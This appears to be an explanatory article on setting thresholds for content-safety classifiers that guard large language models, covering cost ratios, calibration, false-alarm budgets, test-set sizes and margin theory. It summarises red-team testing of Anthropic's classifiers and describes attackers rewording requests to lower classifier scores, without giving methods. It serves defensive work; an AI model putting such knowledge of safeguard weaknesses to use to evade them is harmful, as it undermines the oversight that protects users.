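# Setting the threshold of a content-safety classifier under adversarial attack

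## Scores, thresholds and the distance between them

A content-safety classifier is an automated system that estimates how likely a piece of content is to be harmful. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these classifiers alongside the main model to stop dangerous requests and answers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for something potentially harmful, or when the model produces it, and then block the response.

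The classifier gives content a score, and a higher score means that the content is more likely to be harmful. The system blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the operator, so a lower threshold is stricter. A threshold that is too low blocks ordinary questions from nurses, students and network administrators, while one that is too high lets harmful requests through. Some people alter their requests to lower the score, and an operator who expects this may want to block content that looks only slightly suspicious.

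An input classifier reads the request before the model answers it, and an output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it. Either can miss harm that is apparent only when the request and answer are read together, as an exchange classifier does. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared an input-plus-output pair with a single exchange classifier at Anthropic. They set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then had testers try to defeat them. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate, although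 two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the ratio reliably. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

Some classifiers, called probes, are small models that read the main model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the internal numbers the main model computes while processing a request. It computes them anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such probes, and Google DeepMind has used this work in deploying probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

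### From a score to a decision

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out the usual arithmetic. Their guard model is a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", and before it answers it assigns a raw number, a logit, to each of the two words. Call these numbers s and u. The score is

p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)),

which lies between 0 and 1. Equal logits give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "unsafe" gives 0.88. The system blocks the content if p is at or above the threshold, for which Wang and Li offer presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

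Operators cannot always choose the threshold. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each of 13 categories of harm and a yes-or-no flag, but *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not expose the threshold behind the flag. The decision can also have more than two outcomes. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla-language prompts that uses one threshold on the probability of harm to refuse a prompt and another on the classifier's uncertainty to send it for review.

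All of this presupposes scores that spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons in words before giving its verdict and found 99.8% of its scores at practically zero or one. Moving the threshold of such a guard does almost nothing until it does too much: with false alarms held to 1% of harmless content, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches. A simpler guard in the same comparison gave graded scores with good calibration, which means that its stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies. ("Calibrating a threshold" is a different matter, and means choosing it from data held out of training.)

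Researchers often compare guards at a threshold of 0.5, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does, because a common threshold makes the results comparable. But there is no special reason to use 0.5 in a deployed system.

### Three meanings of "decision boundary"

Engineers and policy staff can mean different things by "the boundary". The policy line separates content the written rules are meant to permit from content they are meant to prohibit. The learned boundary is the set of inputs that the trained classifier rates as equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The deployed threshold is the score at which the system starts to block content.

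Suppose a network administrator asks a model to list which services on her company's servers are reachable from the internet. Anthropic's published rules for cybersecurity requests class the scanning of publicly accessible systems as "low-risk dual use", a category that Anthropic does not consider highly concerning and in which it expects to allow many requests. Assume, then, that her request is on the permitted side of the policy line. If the classifier gives it a score of 0.4, which is also on the harmless side of the learned boundary, a system with a threshold of 0.3 will still block it.

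Now suppose a user words a permitted request more curtly and it scores 0.6. The policy and her purpose have not changed, but the classifier's learned boundary now puts the request on the harmful side. A threshold of 0.5 would block it. A threshold of 0.7 would correctly let it through, but only because a lax threshold happened to offset the classifier's mistake. Anyone who looks only at what the system blocks cannot tell these cases apart.

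The line between allowed and prohibited content moves when people change the rules, and it differs from platform to platform. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of consensual adult content, which X permits with proper labelling and some Reddit communities restrict. The line can be hard to locate even under one set of rules. When Ding and colleagues had a language model draft category and severity labels for human annotators to check, the model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. Some of the disagreement is model error, but the labels used five tiers of severity, and reasonable readers disagree about the middle tiers.

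Engineers move a classifier's learned boundary by retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. The threshold is a setting that engineers can change without retraining. *BanglaVeilGuard* uses two refusal thresholds for one trained classifier, 0.43 for its experiments and 0.35 for uses where catching more harm matters most.

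Changing the threshold is easy, but it often cannot replace the other adjustments. Ding and colleagues tested existing guards under strict, moderate and loose versions of a policy and picked a new threshold for each guard that gave a usable probability. For one of them, Qwen3Guard, the F1 score on prompts was still 19.2% lower under its worst policy than under its best. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of blocks that were correct. A threshold only divides the classifier's ranking at a chosen point, so if the ranking puts a mild insult above a serious threat, moving the threshold cannot correct the order.

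### Margins in score, input and representation space

A margin is the distance between a correctly classified input and the boundary or threshold in use. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) criticizes researchers for using the word interchangeably for distances in three different spaces.

In score space, the margin is the difference between the score and the threshold, so a harmful request that scores 0.8 against a threshold of 0.5 has a margin of 0.3. In input space, it is the smallest change to the request that would flip the decision. For an image, one can measure that change in pixel values. Text has no agreed measure of distance, though one can count altered words. In representation space, the margin is a distance between activations, and *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) showed that one can define it at any layer of a network.

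The distance between two prompts in input space can be very different from the distance between them in a classifier's representation. "How do I check my server for open ports?" and "How do I check their server for open ports?" differ by one word, but a good classifier should place them well apart because the second may concern someone else's property. A paraphrase of the first question may share almost no words with it, but the classifier should place the two very close together.

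The sizes of these distances can also mislead. Multiplying a network's output by ten, and scaling the threshold to match, makes every margin in raw score space ten times larger without changing any decision. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that such rescaling leaves the network exactly as vulnerable as before. Margins in representation space can be inflated in a similar way. Multiplying one layer's weights by a large constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant can make the margin in the representation between them arbitrarily wide.

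What connects score space to input space is steepness, that is, how fast the score changes as the input changes. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, proved that

input margin ≥ score margin / steepest slope nearby,

where the slope is the norm of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which its outputs respond to its inputs. Take a score margin of 1.5. If the score can change by at most 0.5 per unit of input, the input has to move by at least 3 units before the decision flips. If the slope can reach 30, the guarantee shrinks to 0.05. Both inputs look equally safe to someone who sees only the score.

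In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether score margins are a usable guide to input margins. They took image classifiers trained to resist small alterations, estimated the input margins of 10,000 test pictures and checked whether the score margins ranked the pictures in the same order. For most models they largely did, with a correlation of up to 0.86. Two models were exceptions, and they could not have been identified from their scores alone. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that input margins may mean little for models without such training, because every input can lie close to the boundary. The study covered only image models, so the finding may not carry over to text moderation.

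### Buffer, reach and the two kinds of error

A buffer is the distance by which an operator moves the threshold to the harmless side of the learned boundary to block doubtful content. Anthropic calls its version a "safety margin". The reach of an attack is the farthest it can move an input's score towards the threshold. Both are distances on the classifier's score scale. If the learned boundary lies at 2 and a harmful request scores 3.5, an attack with a reach of 1 can lower the score to 2.5, which a threshold of 2 still blocks. An attack with a reach of 2 can lower it to 1.5, which gets past that threshold. A buffer of 1 moves the threshold to 1, so the system blocks the request again.

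The operator sets the buffer in score space, but the attacker changes the input. How much a given change in the input moves the score depends on the steepness of the classifier, which the operator cannot determine from the threshold.

Every threshold produces a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless content that the system blocks, and a miss rate, the share of harmful content that it lets through. Together, these rates are the threshold's operating point. With the classifier fixed, lowering the threshold can reduce misses only at the risk of more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues explain that this tradeoff is severe in cybersecurity because harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, so legitimate users write many of the prompts that score just below the threshold.

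### A worked example

This example illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. One request in 10,000 is harmful. Scores, like logits, can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmless and harmful examples, its learned boundary is at a score of 2, where the two curves cross. With the threshold there, 2.3% of harmless requests score above it and 2.3% of harmful requests score below it.

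In a million requests, about 100 are harmful, and the system catches 98 of them. It also flags 2.3% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which comes to some 22,700 false alarms, or about 233 for each harmful request it stops. This ratio is so high because harmful requests are rarer in deployment than they were in training, not because the classifier has got worse. The two curves are equally high at a score of 2, so that score gives no information about whether a request is harmful. A request with that score has the same one in 10,000 chance of being harmful as a request picked at random.

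| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms per harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 16 |
| 2 (learned boundary) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 233 |
| 1 (buffer of 1) | 15.9% | 0.13% | about 1,590 |

In a million requests, a buffer of 1 lets the system catch two more harmful ones but causes roughly 136,000 more false alarms. Few operators would accept that for ordinary traffic. The 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues used would raise the threshold in this example to 3.1, above the learned boundary, and about 18% of harmful requests would then get through. Real classifiers may separate the two groups better than this one does, and real scores seldom form bell curves, but the rarity of harmful requests favors a higher threshold whatever the shape of the distributions.

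The case for a buffer has to rest on the people who alter their requests to evade the classifier, because the two extra catches are not reason enough. The table can't show how often those people would succeed, since its miss rates describe harmful requests whose scores nobody has tried to lower. How far below the learned boundary should the threshold lie, given the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm? Does that distance still protect anyone when an opponent chooses the inputs?

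## Choosing a threshold for ordinary traffic

When nobody is trying to evade the classifier, an operator can set the threshold in one of two ways. One is to weight each kind of error by its severity and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. The other is to limit the share of harmless requests that the system may block and accept the resulting miss rate.

### Putting a price on each error

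Suppose the classifier gives the true probability p that a request is harmful. Blocking the request is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and letting it through is a mistake with probability p. Let a false alarm cost C_FA and a miss cost C_miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_miss, so blocking is at least as cheap when

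(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss, that is, when p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule in a more general form. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the system should block anything with a probability of harm above about 0.1%, even though nearly all requests at that probability are harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

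The rule gives a probability, and the worked example needs a score. At a score of x, the bell curve for harmful requests is exp(4x − 8) times as high as the curve for harmless ones, but harmless requests are 9,999 times as common. The odds that a request with that score is harmful are therefore exp(4x − 8) / 9,999. Setting these odds equal to C_FA / C_miss and solving for x gives

threshold = 2 + ¼ × ln(9,999 × C_FA / C_miss).

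| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Block above this probability of harm | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3.15 | 0.08% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.85 | 20% | 0.08% |

At a ratio of 10,000, the threshold is at the learned boundary because the severity of a miss just offsets the rarity of harmful requests. Ordinary traffic justifies a buffer only at higher ratios, and the buffer of 1 considered earlier is the best choice only at a ratio of about 546,000.

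One can check the rule by comparing the weighted total of errors at different thresholds. A threshold of 2.58 produces about 5,000 false alarms and 7.7 misses per million requests. If each miss counts as 1,000 false alarms, the total is equivalent to 12,700 false alarms, compared with about 25,000 at a threshold of 2.00 and about 20,600 at 3.15.

Nobody knows these ratios precisely, but a tenfold error in the ratio moves the threshold by only 0.58. That shift still matters to users, because lowering the threshold from 2.58 to 2.00 more than quadruples the false alarms.

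Elkan recommends measuring all outcomes from one fixed baseline, such as the situation before the decision. An operator who counts the value of an answer as a loss for every wrongful refusal and also as a gain for every correct answer has counted it twice and will set the threshold too high.

The consequences of a decision can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. Under the rule, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 3.8%. A content-safety system has more reason than a bank to vary its threshold, because missing a request for help with a pathogen does far more than ten times the harm of missing an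 insult. Wang and Li designed OpenGuardrails so that each request can carry its own threshold and its own list of prohibited categories.

### Correcting for how rare harm is

Before applying the cost rule, the operator has to correct the score for any difference between the proportion of harmful examples in the training data and in real traffic. Elkan proved a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the operator multiplies the odds it reports by the ratio of harmful to harmless requests in deployment. For example, a score of 0.91 means odds of about 10 to 1 in the training data. If one request in 10,000 is harmful in deployment, the corrected odds are 10 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.1%.

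For such a classifier, the right blocking threshold is a reported probability of 0.91 if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The customary 0.5 is right if a miss is 10,000 times as bad, which most operators who use it probably haven't considered. By the same arithmetic, Wang and Li's presets of 0.3 and 0.7 suit ratios of about 23,000 and 4,300, a narrow range for settings meant to serve very different customers.

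An engineer could instead change the training data until 0.5 becomes the right cutoff. If the data have the natural mix and the cost ratio is 1,000, each harmless example would get a thousandth of its original weight. Elkan argued that such rebalancing has little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods he studied, and recommended training on the data as they are and adjusting the decision afterwards. His conversion between base rates assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests change, and that requests of each kind in deployment still resemble those in training.

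### Whether guard scores are probabilities

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, and those of the 2024 guard models generally were not. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on twelve public benchmarks and reported the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

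The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts, from the guard WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. Several guards assigned a confidence of 90% or more to most of their verdicts. The error also depended heavily on the data. For the original Llama-Guard, it was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another.

Attacks made calibration worse. On prompts altered by various known attacks, WildGuard had the best F1 of the guards tested, 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. F1 measures only whether the verdicts were right, and they mostly were. The probabilities were too inaccurate to use for weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed detections.

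Suppose the guard in the worked example is overconfident and squares the odds, so that it reports 100 to 1 where 10 to 1 would be correct. With a cost ratio of 1,000, an operator who trusts the guard and blocks at a reported probability of 0.91 in effect sets the threshold at 2.29 instead of 2.58. False alarms rise from 0.5% to 1.1%, misses fall from 7.7% to 4.3%, and the total cost grows by about a fifth. The increase is moderate here because squaring the odds doesn't change how the guard ranks inputs.

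Temperature scaling can correct this kind of overconfidence. It divides the guard's logits by a constant fitted on held-out data, which pulls extreme probabilities towards 0.5 without changing the order of the scores. Liu and colleagues fitted the constant on one benchmark and applied it to the others. Llama-Guard's average error on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but WildGuard's error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried adjusting each guard's scores using the score it gives to an empty input. This helped most guards on prompts but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%.

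Part of the problem is that a guard's score for a response can measure something other than the safety of the response. Liu and colleagues had Llama-Guard judge a blank response paired with real prompts. A blank response is harmless whatever the prompt, but the guard's average probability of "safe" was 62.1% after harmless prompts and 29.0% after harmful ones. Rescaling such scores can't turn them into probabilities that the response is harmful.

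Newer guards can be much better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a calibration error of 4.3% for its simpler guard, which gives a verdict without first reasoning in words, and temperature scaling reduced this to 1.5%. The measurement used a standard benchmark, not attacked prompts, so the concern raised by WildGuard's result remains.

Elkan encountered the same problem in naive Bayes, an older kind of classifier whose probabilities are too extreme but whose ranking tends to be correct. He advised finding the best threshold by trial on data, which is sensible for guards as well. However, *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that when a model cannot represent the true probabilities, fitting it in the usual way and then moving the threshold is not optimal, and that the best fit depends on the cost ratio. An operator for whom one kind of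 error is much worse than the other may therefore gain from a classifier trained with that ratio in mind.

### Why the best F1 is a poor guide

Guard developers often find a threshold by trial, but they usually choose the one that maximizes F1. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) collected 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages and tested three guards at different thresholds. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked near 0.1 and declined as the threshold rose, so the usual threshold of 0.5 understated how well they could perform. For the third, a general-purpose model called Gemma-3-it 27B, F1 hardly changed with the threshold.

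An F1 peak at a threshold of 0.1 is evidence of bad calibration. With perfectly calibrated scores, F1 is highest at a threshold equal to half the best F1. Where half the items are harmful, as in most of this benchmark, blocking everything already gives an F1 of 0.67, so a calibrated guard's F1 would peak at a threshold between 0.33 and 0.5. The two guards must have scored much of the harmful content far too low.

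Tasawong and colleagues also looked at items that their annotators could not agree on, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family. The guards mostly scored these items near 0 or near 1, rather than near the middle of the range as one would hope. This is unfortunate because an operator chooses a threshold largely to settle such cases.

It doesn't follow that operators should set their guards to 0.1, because F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, and that share is far lower in real traffic. In the worked example, F1 peaks at a threshold of about 2 when half the requests are harmful. When one in 10,000 is harmful, it peaks at about 4.1, where the system misses 52% of harmful requests. F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and when harmful requests are that rare, the easiest way to avoid errors is to block almost nothing.

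### Fixing a false-alarm budget

An operator who distrusts the probabilities, or cannot quantify the harm of a miss, can set a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold that gives the fewest misses within it. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification, after a method of hypothesis testing.

The 0.1% refusal rate of Cunningham and colleagues is such a budget. In the worked example, it sets the threshold at 3.09 and lets through 18% of harmful requests. Loosening the budget to 1% lowers the threshold to 2.33 and the miss rate to 4.7%. The operator needs only the scores of harmless requests to find either threshold. It does not matter how rare harmful requests are or whether the scores are calibrated, because the budget uses only the order of the scores. Squaring the odds upset the cost calculation above, but here it would not change which requests are refused.

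Setting a false-alarm budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. By the cost rule, a budget of 0.1% is right in this example if a miss is about 128 times as bad as a false alarm, and a budget of 1% is right if it is about 2,700 times as bad. An operator who thinks 128 is far too low for a miss that gives someone help with a pathogen has to loosen the budget or obtain a classifier that separates the two groups better.

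The threshold can also be set by capping the miss rate. A cap of 1% puts the threshold at 1.67 and blocks 4.7% of harmless requests. A cap of 0.1% lowers the threshold to 0.91 and blocks 18%, or about 181,000 of every million harmless requests.

To meet a budget, an operator still needs scores that spread out, and the reasoning guard's scores pile up at 0 and 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested only one such guard, but coarse scores also occur elsewhere. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used general-purpose language models to score emails for phishing and got only 10 or 11 distinct values. Ten values give an operator about ten operating points, and the one nearest to the budget may be well below it.

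Some guards give no score. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) considers general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. The operator can adjust only the instructions, so the method searches for a wording with a miss rate certified to be below a limit and as few false alarms as possible. The search has to account for inadequate wordings that pass the test by luck. If each of twenty such wordings had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

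The false-alarm budget should apply to each answer rather than each check, because users experience the rate per answer. A guard that reads an answer as the model writes it may check it after every sentence, and each check can raise a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, twenty independent checks would interrupt about 2% of harmless answers. Checks on the same answer are not independent, but false alarms still accumulate. When *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* ran its simpler guard this way at a threshold of 0.5, the guard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and 28.5% of harmless ones.

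### How many test cases a claim needs

The rates in the worked example are exact because the curves are known. A real operator has to estimate the rates from test cases, and a threshold that only just meets a limit on the test data will often exceed that limit in use.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this with simulated scores in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each and, for each set, chose the lowest threshold that kept its false-alarm rate to 5%. About half of those thresholds had a true false-alarm rate above 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, a common method of reusing data for testing, did no better. This is expected, because an estimate with no safety allowance is about as likely to be too low as too high.

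Their remedy uses only the order of the scores. Written for a cap on misses, it works as follows. The operator sets aside n harmful cases that played no part in training, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. Putting the threshold at the k-th lowest score means missing k − 1 of the test cases. If the true miss rate were exactly α, the probability of seeing so few misses would be

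P = Σ C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The operator takes the largest k for which P is at most δ, the accepted risk of being wrong. The miss rate then stays within α with a confidence of at least 1 − δ, whatever the shape of the score distribution and whatever kind of classifier produced the scores.

The strictest option is k = 1, which puts the threshold at the lowest harmful score so that the system misses none of the test cases. Then P is simply (1 − α)^n, and the method works only if

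n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the operator needs at least 299 harmful test cases. For a miss rate below 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995. The same minimums apply to harmless test cases when the operator caps false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the guarantee requires no minimum amount of training data. More training data can improve the other error rate but cannot replace the held-out cases.

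Using the minimum number of test cases has another drawback. With 299 cases, the threshold has to sit at the lowest score among them, so a single unusual case can lower it. A larger test set lets the operator tolerate some misses and still make the same claim. The table shows this for the worked example, with a claimed miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The thresholds are the medians that the method would produce.

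| Harmful test cases | Test misses allowed | Threshold | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 1.17 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.40 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 1.61 | 5.4% |
| Unlimited | 1% | 1.67 | 4.7% |

An operator with the minimum number of cases therefore blocks more than twice as many harmless requests as one who knows the distribution exactly. The extra strictness compensates for uncertainty about the score distribution, so it isn't a buffer against attackers.

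Harmful test cases are harder to collect than harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 299 harmful requests in real traffic means reviewing about three million requests, and finding 2,995 means reviewing about thirty million. An operator can't avoid this work by reviewing only flagged requests, because that sample contains none of the harmful requests the classifier missed. An operator who wants a separate claim for each category of harm also needs a separate test set for each, which comes to 3,887 cases for 13 categories at the 1% level.

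Tong and colleagues give an idea of what a small sample can support. They applied their method to records of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. For the best of their three classifiers, they suggested capping missed onsets at 20%, with 90% confidence, if political scientists wanted to keep false alarms within 40%.

Published guards are sometimes tested on sets of about that size. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of an attack detector to 0.65 on validation data and reported an F1 of 0.92 on 50 test cases. Even if all 50 had been attacks and the detector had caught every one, the result would have shown with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below 5.8%. *GuardNet* describes the 50 cases as a feasibility probe that cannot support claims of statistical significance. A further test on 200 cases could at best have shown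 a miss rate below 1.5%.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control asks for fewer test cases and promises less. *CORA* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, sets out the formula. Adapted to misses, the rule is to take the highest threshold for which

(misses among the n test cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as a miss. The rule therefore needs at least 99 harmful test cases for a limit of 1% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%. With 299 cases and a limit of 1%, it allows two test misses, whereas the method of Tong and colleagues allows none.

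The limit holds only for the average over all the test sets that the operator might have drawn. With 299 test cases and two misses, about 42% of possible test sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 1%. The operator has only one test set and cannot tell whether it is one of these. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this average guarantee with a high-confidence guarantee, and recommends the high-confidence one when a single violation would be serious and enough test cases are available. The most dangerous categories of content meet the first condition, but test cases for them are particularly scarce.

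*CORA* limits harmful actions as a share of all actions. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, a content-safety system could block nothing and still meet a 1% limit on that share. To limit the miss rate, the operator has to apply the formula to harmful cases only.

Bista and colleagues measured how much recall is lost when a conformal allowance protects harmless content. With Claude Sonnet 4 classifying emails, the false-alarm rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8% and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The gain was modest with BERT, a smaller classifier. When phishing made up 2% of the mail, the allowance prevented 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails (95% confidence interval 10 to 43). Phishing detection is a different task from content moderation, so only the direction of the trade-off is likely to carry over.

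### The same source

The method of Tong and colleagues and conformal risk control both assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Tong and colleagues require independent cases from one unchanging distribution, which they name as a limitation. Conformal methods require exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which shuffling the test and future cases together would not change their joint probability. Bista and colleagues therefore leave robustness to changes in the data to be tested by experiment.

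Ordinary traffic can break the assumption even without attackers. Tasawong and colleagues found that guards separated harmful from harmless prompts less well in Southeast Asian languages than in English, so the error rates of a threshold chosen on English prompts may change when a service gains users in Burma. Replacing the main model can also change an output classifier's error rates. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on answers written by one language model and 49.4% on answers written by another.

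Attackers deliberately alter their requests to evade the classifier, which can raise the miss rate above the one measured on the original test cases. In the worked example, a threshold of 1.67 misses 1% of harmful requests. If attackers lower the average harmful score from 4 to 3, the same threshold misses 9.2%. Adding more of the original test cases would not reveal this change, and recalibrating the threshold on attacked samples helps only to the extent that future attacks resemble those samples.

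## What margin-based generalisation theory promises

Margin theory offers an operator who has few harmful test cases a way to learn more from the training data. It gives an upper bound on a classifier's error on new data, based on the width of its margins on the training examples. The theorems don't directly support adding a buffer, because they concern margins that the classifier achieves in training. A buffer is also a distance from the learned boundary, but it comes from moving the threshold afterwards.

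### Why wide margins are evidence

A model's low error on its training examples is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones, because a flexible model can memorise the training set. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained a network on photographs with randomly assigned labels. It reached zero training error, even though no network can do better than chance on new photographs with random labels.

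A bad classifier is less likely to separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones by a wide margin than by a narrow one. When the margin is wide, the boundary can tilt slightly without changing any decision on those examples, so a rough description of the classifier works as well as an exact one. There are far fewer rough descriptions than exact ones, and with fewer candidates there is less chance that a bad one fits the training examples by accident. The search for a good wording of a guard's instructions carried the same risk of an accidental fit.

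*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) builds on earlier work to turn this idea into a proof for linear classifiers. The proof rounds each classifier to a point on a grid. A margin of γ allows a rounding error of up to γ/2, so about 1/γ² coordinates are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, a margin of 0.2 needs about 25 coordinates and a margin of 0.1 needs about 100. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so narrower margins leave far more candidates.

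### The standard bound

Let h(x) be the number that a classifier h gives to an input x, with zero at the learned boundary and positive numbers on the harmful side. Let y be +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one. The margin in score space is then y × h(x), which is positive when the decision is correct. Take n training examples drawn independently from one source, and choose a margin γ before looking at them. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in the model class H satisfies

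error(h) ≤ M_γ(h) + (2/γ) × R_n(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Here error(h) is the probability that h misclassifies a new example from the same source. M_γ(h) is the share of training examples with a margin below γ, including all the misclassified ones. The last term grows as δ, the accepted risk that the bound is false, shrinks. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove a more general theorem in *Balancing the Scales*, with a separate margin for each class. This bound follows when the two margins are equal.

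R_n(H) is the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures its richness:

R_n(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) × Σ σ_i × h(x_i) ].

Each σ_i is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, and E is the average over the flips and the possible training inputs. In effect, the complexity measures how well the best classifier in the class can match labels assigned by coin flip. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, by Bartlett and Mendelson, describes this as correlation with a noise sequence. A class of one classifier has a complexity of 0, because a fixed classifier matches coin flips no better than chance on average. A class that can produce any pattern of +1 and −1 has a complexity of 1, and the bound is then useless because it exceeds 100%.

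A larger γ shrinks the complexity term, but more training examples then have margins below γ. The bound is good only if most examples have margins that are wide relative to the richness of the class. An engineer who chooses γ after seeing the data needs a weaker bound, such as the one in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019), which has 4/γ in place of 2/γ.

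The proof first replaces the error count, which scores each example 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, with a smoother quantity called the ramp loss. The ramp loss is also 1 for wrong decisions, but it falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of γ. It is never smaller than the error count, so the average ramp loss on new data is at least the error rate. On the training data, the average ramp loss is at most M_γ(h), because any example with a margin of γ or more contributes nothing.

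The next step is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between average ramp loss on the training data and on new data for every classifier in the class at once. The bound must cover them all because training chooses a classifier after looking at the data. The proof uses a second sample of n examples to stand in for new data. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample leaves the probability of the two samples unchanged, so each swap can be decided by a coin flip. It follows that the expected value of the largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. Changing one training example alters the largest gap by at most 1/n, which gives the confidence term.

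The factor 1/γ comes from the steepness of the ramp. Since the ramp falls by 1 over a distance of γ, a change in the score can change the loss by at most 1/γ times as much. The complexity of the ramp losses is therefore at most 1/γ times the complexity of the scores. An ordinary error count has no such limit because it jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary.

### What the bound gives for a linear classifier

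Suppose the n inputs are vectors of length 1 and the classifier computes h(x) = w · x, with weights w of length at most 1. For any set of random signs, the best weights point in the direction of the signed sum of the inputs. That sum has an average length of at most √n, because the random signs make most of it cancel. Dividing by n gives a Rademacher complexity of at most 1/√n.

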